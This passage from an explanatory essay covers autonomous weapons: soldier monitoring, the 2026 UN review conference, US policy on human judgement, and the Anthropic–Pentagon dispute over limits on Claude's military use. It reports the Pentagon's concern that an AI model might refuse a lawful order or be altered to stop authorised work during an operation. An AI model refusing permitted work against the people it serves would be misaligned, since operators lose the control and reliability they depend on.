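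Lin, Abney and Bekey worried in their 2008 report that such monitoring by a robot could damage the trust that holds a unit together. This concern matters because soldiers rely on one another to stay alive. But some of the loyalty it would threaten is the kind that kept witnesses silent in Afghanistan, and armies already accept monitoring by inspectors and military police.

The patrols that carried throwdowns would have had good reason to leave the robot behind, break it or keep it facing away from what they were doing. The robot could also report a lawful shooting as a murder, so an investigator would need to examine its report before anyone was punished. The report would also have to go to someone outside the unit's chain of command, or staff officers could edit it as they edited the Australian patrols' accounts.

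### Which soldier diplomats have in mind

Governments and campaigners have compared soldiers with machines at the United Nations talks in Geneva. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser to the Red Cross, said in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) that machines can't understand "contextual signals" as a person does. She feared they couldn't tell a soldier still fighting from one who was wounded or trying to surrender. Her comparison assumes that a soldier would notice these signals and act on them.

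Russia argued in a 2022 working paper that autonomous weapons could reduce harm caused by an operator's mistakes, mental state, or ethical and religious attitudes. It thus treated a soldier's moral attitudes as a possible source of harm, although they might also lead him to refuse a criminal order. The United States told the expert group in 2018 that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties, and President Trump wrote in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) that AI could help "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians".

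Human rights groups focus more on who might use the weapons. As WGCU describes their argument, cheap autonomous drones could spread to terrorists and repressive governments, and someone could program a swarm to kill everyone carrying a poster. A government that gave soldiers the same order would have to worry that some would refuse. This objection becomes stronger as the machines get better at recognising targets.

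The Red Cross wants a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. The restrictions in its 2021 position include using the weapons only against targets that are military by nature and only in places without civilians. Those rules would allow a naval gun that shoots down missiles at sea but not an autonomous gun on a public road. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants to ban weapons that target people, along with any that humans can't meaningfully control, according to Anews.

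Supporters of a ban on machines targeting people don't have to prove that machines will always be worse than soldiers. But the ban could prohibit a machine that would have killed fewer civilians than the soldiers it replaced. Supporters would have to accept that result or argue that such machines are too unlikely, or too easy to misuse, to justify an exception.

### What the 2026 review conference agreed

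These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Before the review conference in November 2026, the treaty's expert group had agreed on the elements of a possible instrument. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair told a preparatory meeting that members had adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. The group had left open whether the instrument would be binding.

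Support for binding rules was broad. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the expert group's text. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

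The conference ended on 21 November. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so participants replaced it with "develop", as the conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group now has two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

Diplomats blamed Russia most for the weaker mandate. They accused it of deliberately obstructing the talks and said American delegates looked for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays The Guardian's reporting. The United States had earlier proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Accounts of France and Germany's positions conflict. WGCU lists them among at least 50 countries seeking a strict timetable for binding rules, while Antena 3 includes them among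 the arms-producing countries that preferred a non-binding agreement.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are fair, because the talks now have an instrument to draft, but any country that opposes a binding treaty can still block one in 2028. Supporters could leave the consensus process and write their own treaty, as other states did with landmines. Such a treaty could discourage the weapons even in countries that didn't sign, though it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

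### How much control American policy requires

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". American policy does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts from this review some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against objects such as missiles.

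American officials say human judgement can mean deciding when, where and why to use a weapon. An officer who switches on the checkpoint gun at dusk might therefore satisfy the rule without seeing any of the cars. The Cove, an Australian army website, compares this wording with that of American allies. NATO also refers to "appropriate levels of judgment", while Britain asks for "context-appropriate human involvement". Governments with very different weapons could meet any of these standards.

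A weapon may need approval only because its operating rules require it. According to Just Security, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and doctrine and policy alone make them semi-autonomous. Commanders can change such rules quickly in a war, without waiting for anyone to design or test a new weapon.

American targeting doctrine has started to allow for this change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision that the Pentagon approved without announcement in April 2026. Its chapter on the future describes a shift from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms used for the checkpoint, that is a move from advice to supervision. The chapter also raises the possibility of completely autonomous systems and acknowledges serious moral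 and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That statement describes current practice, so it can be consistent with a chapter about possible future systems.

There are signs that the Pentagon may struggle to supervise its AI systems. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The division that teaches staff about responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten officials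 can't represent the whole department.

The Pentagon is expanding its use of these weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, and an internal memo set 1 October 2027 as the date it would begin operating, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). In June, Trump had ordered the Pentagon to update the weapons directive within 90 days and review it every year. An update could keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but change the policy a great deal by defining "appropriate" more loosely.

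### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed who may restrict what a military machine does. In January the Pentagon decided to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic was negotiating a $200 million contract and wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that the Pentagon rejected any limits set by a private contractor. Hegseth then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which cut it off from military work.

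Anthropic argued that AI models were not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The government replied that the restrictions left it unsure how it could use Claude and that they might disable military systems during an operation. Anthropic was mainly worried about p in the earlier formula, the chance that a machine does something wrong without an unlawful order, while the Pentagon worried that a machine might refuse a lawful order.

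The company challenged the government in two courts, under two laws, with different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation in March and ruled against the Pentagon on 27 August. She called the Pentagon's decision "illegal and baseless", according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). The law in that case focuses on adversaries who might sabotage government systems. The law before the appeals court in Washington is broader, covering "any person" able to disrupt them, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

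On 25 September the Washington court upheld the Pentagon's other designation by two votes to one. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority opinion, in which the judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorised and necessary. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

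The Pentagon has a reasonable case that elected governments, rather than companies, should decide how to fight wars. A company's restrictions could stop a lawful operation halfway through, and voters can't remove its executives. But Anthropic also made a factual claim about reliability, which a court can't settle by deciding who has authority over the military. If the claim is right, a contract that permits every lawful use won't make the model better at telling a family from an attacker.

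Law-following AI would not have settled this dispute. An agent built to refuse illegal orders would still carry out a lawful autonomous attack, one of the uses Anthropic wanted to rule out. Such an agent would fit the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use", as long as its standard for what was lawful matched the Pentagon's.

Trump's June memorandum directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The systems must also operate within the law, and commanders remain accountable for protecting civil liberties. A minimally just missile could meet these conditions if the Pentagon had approved its list of protected places. But the manufacturer could not keep a hospital on the list if the Pentagon wanted it removed.
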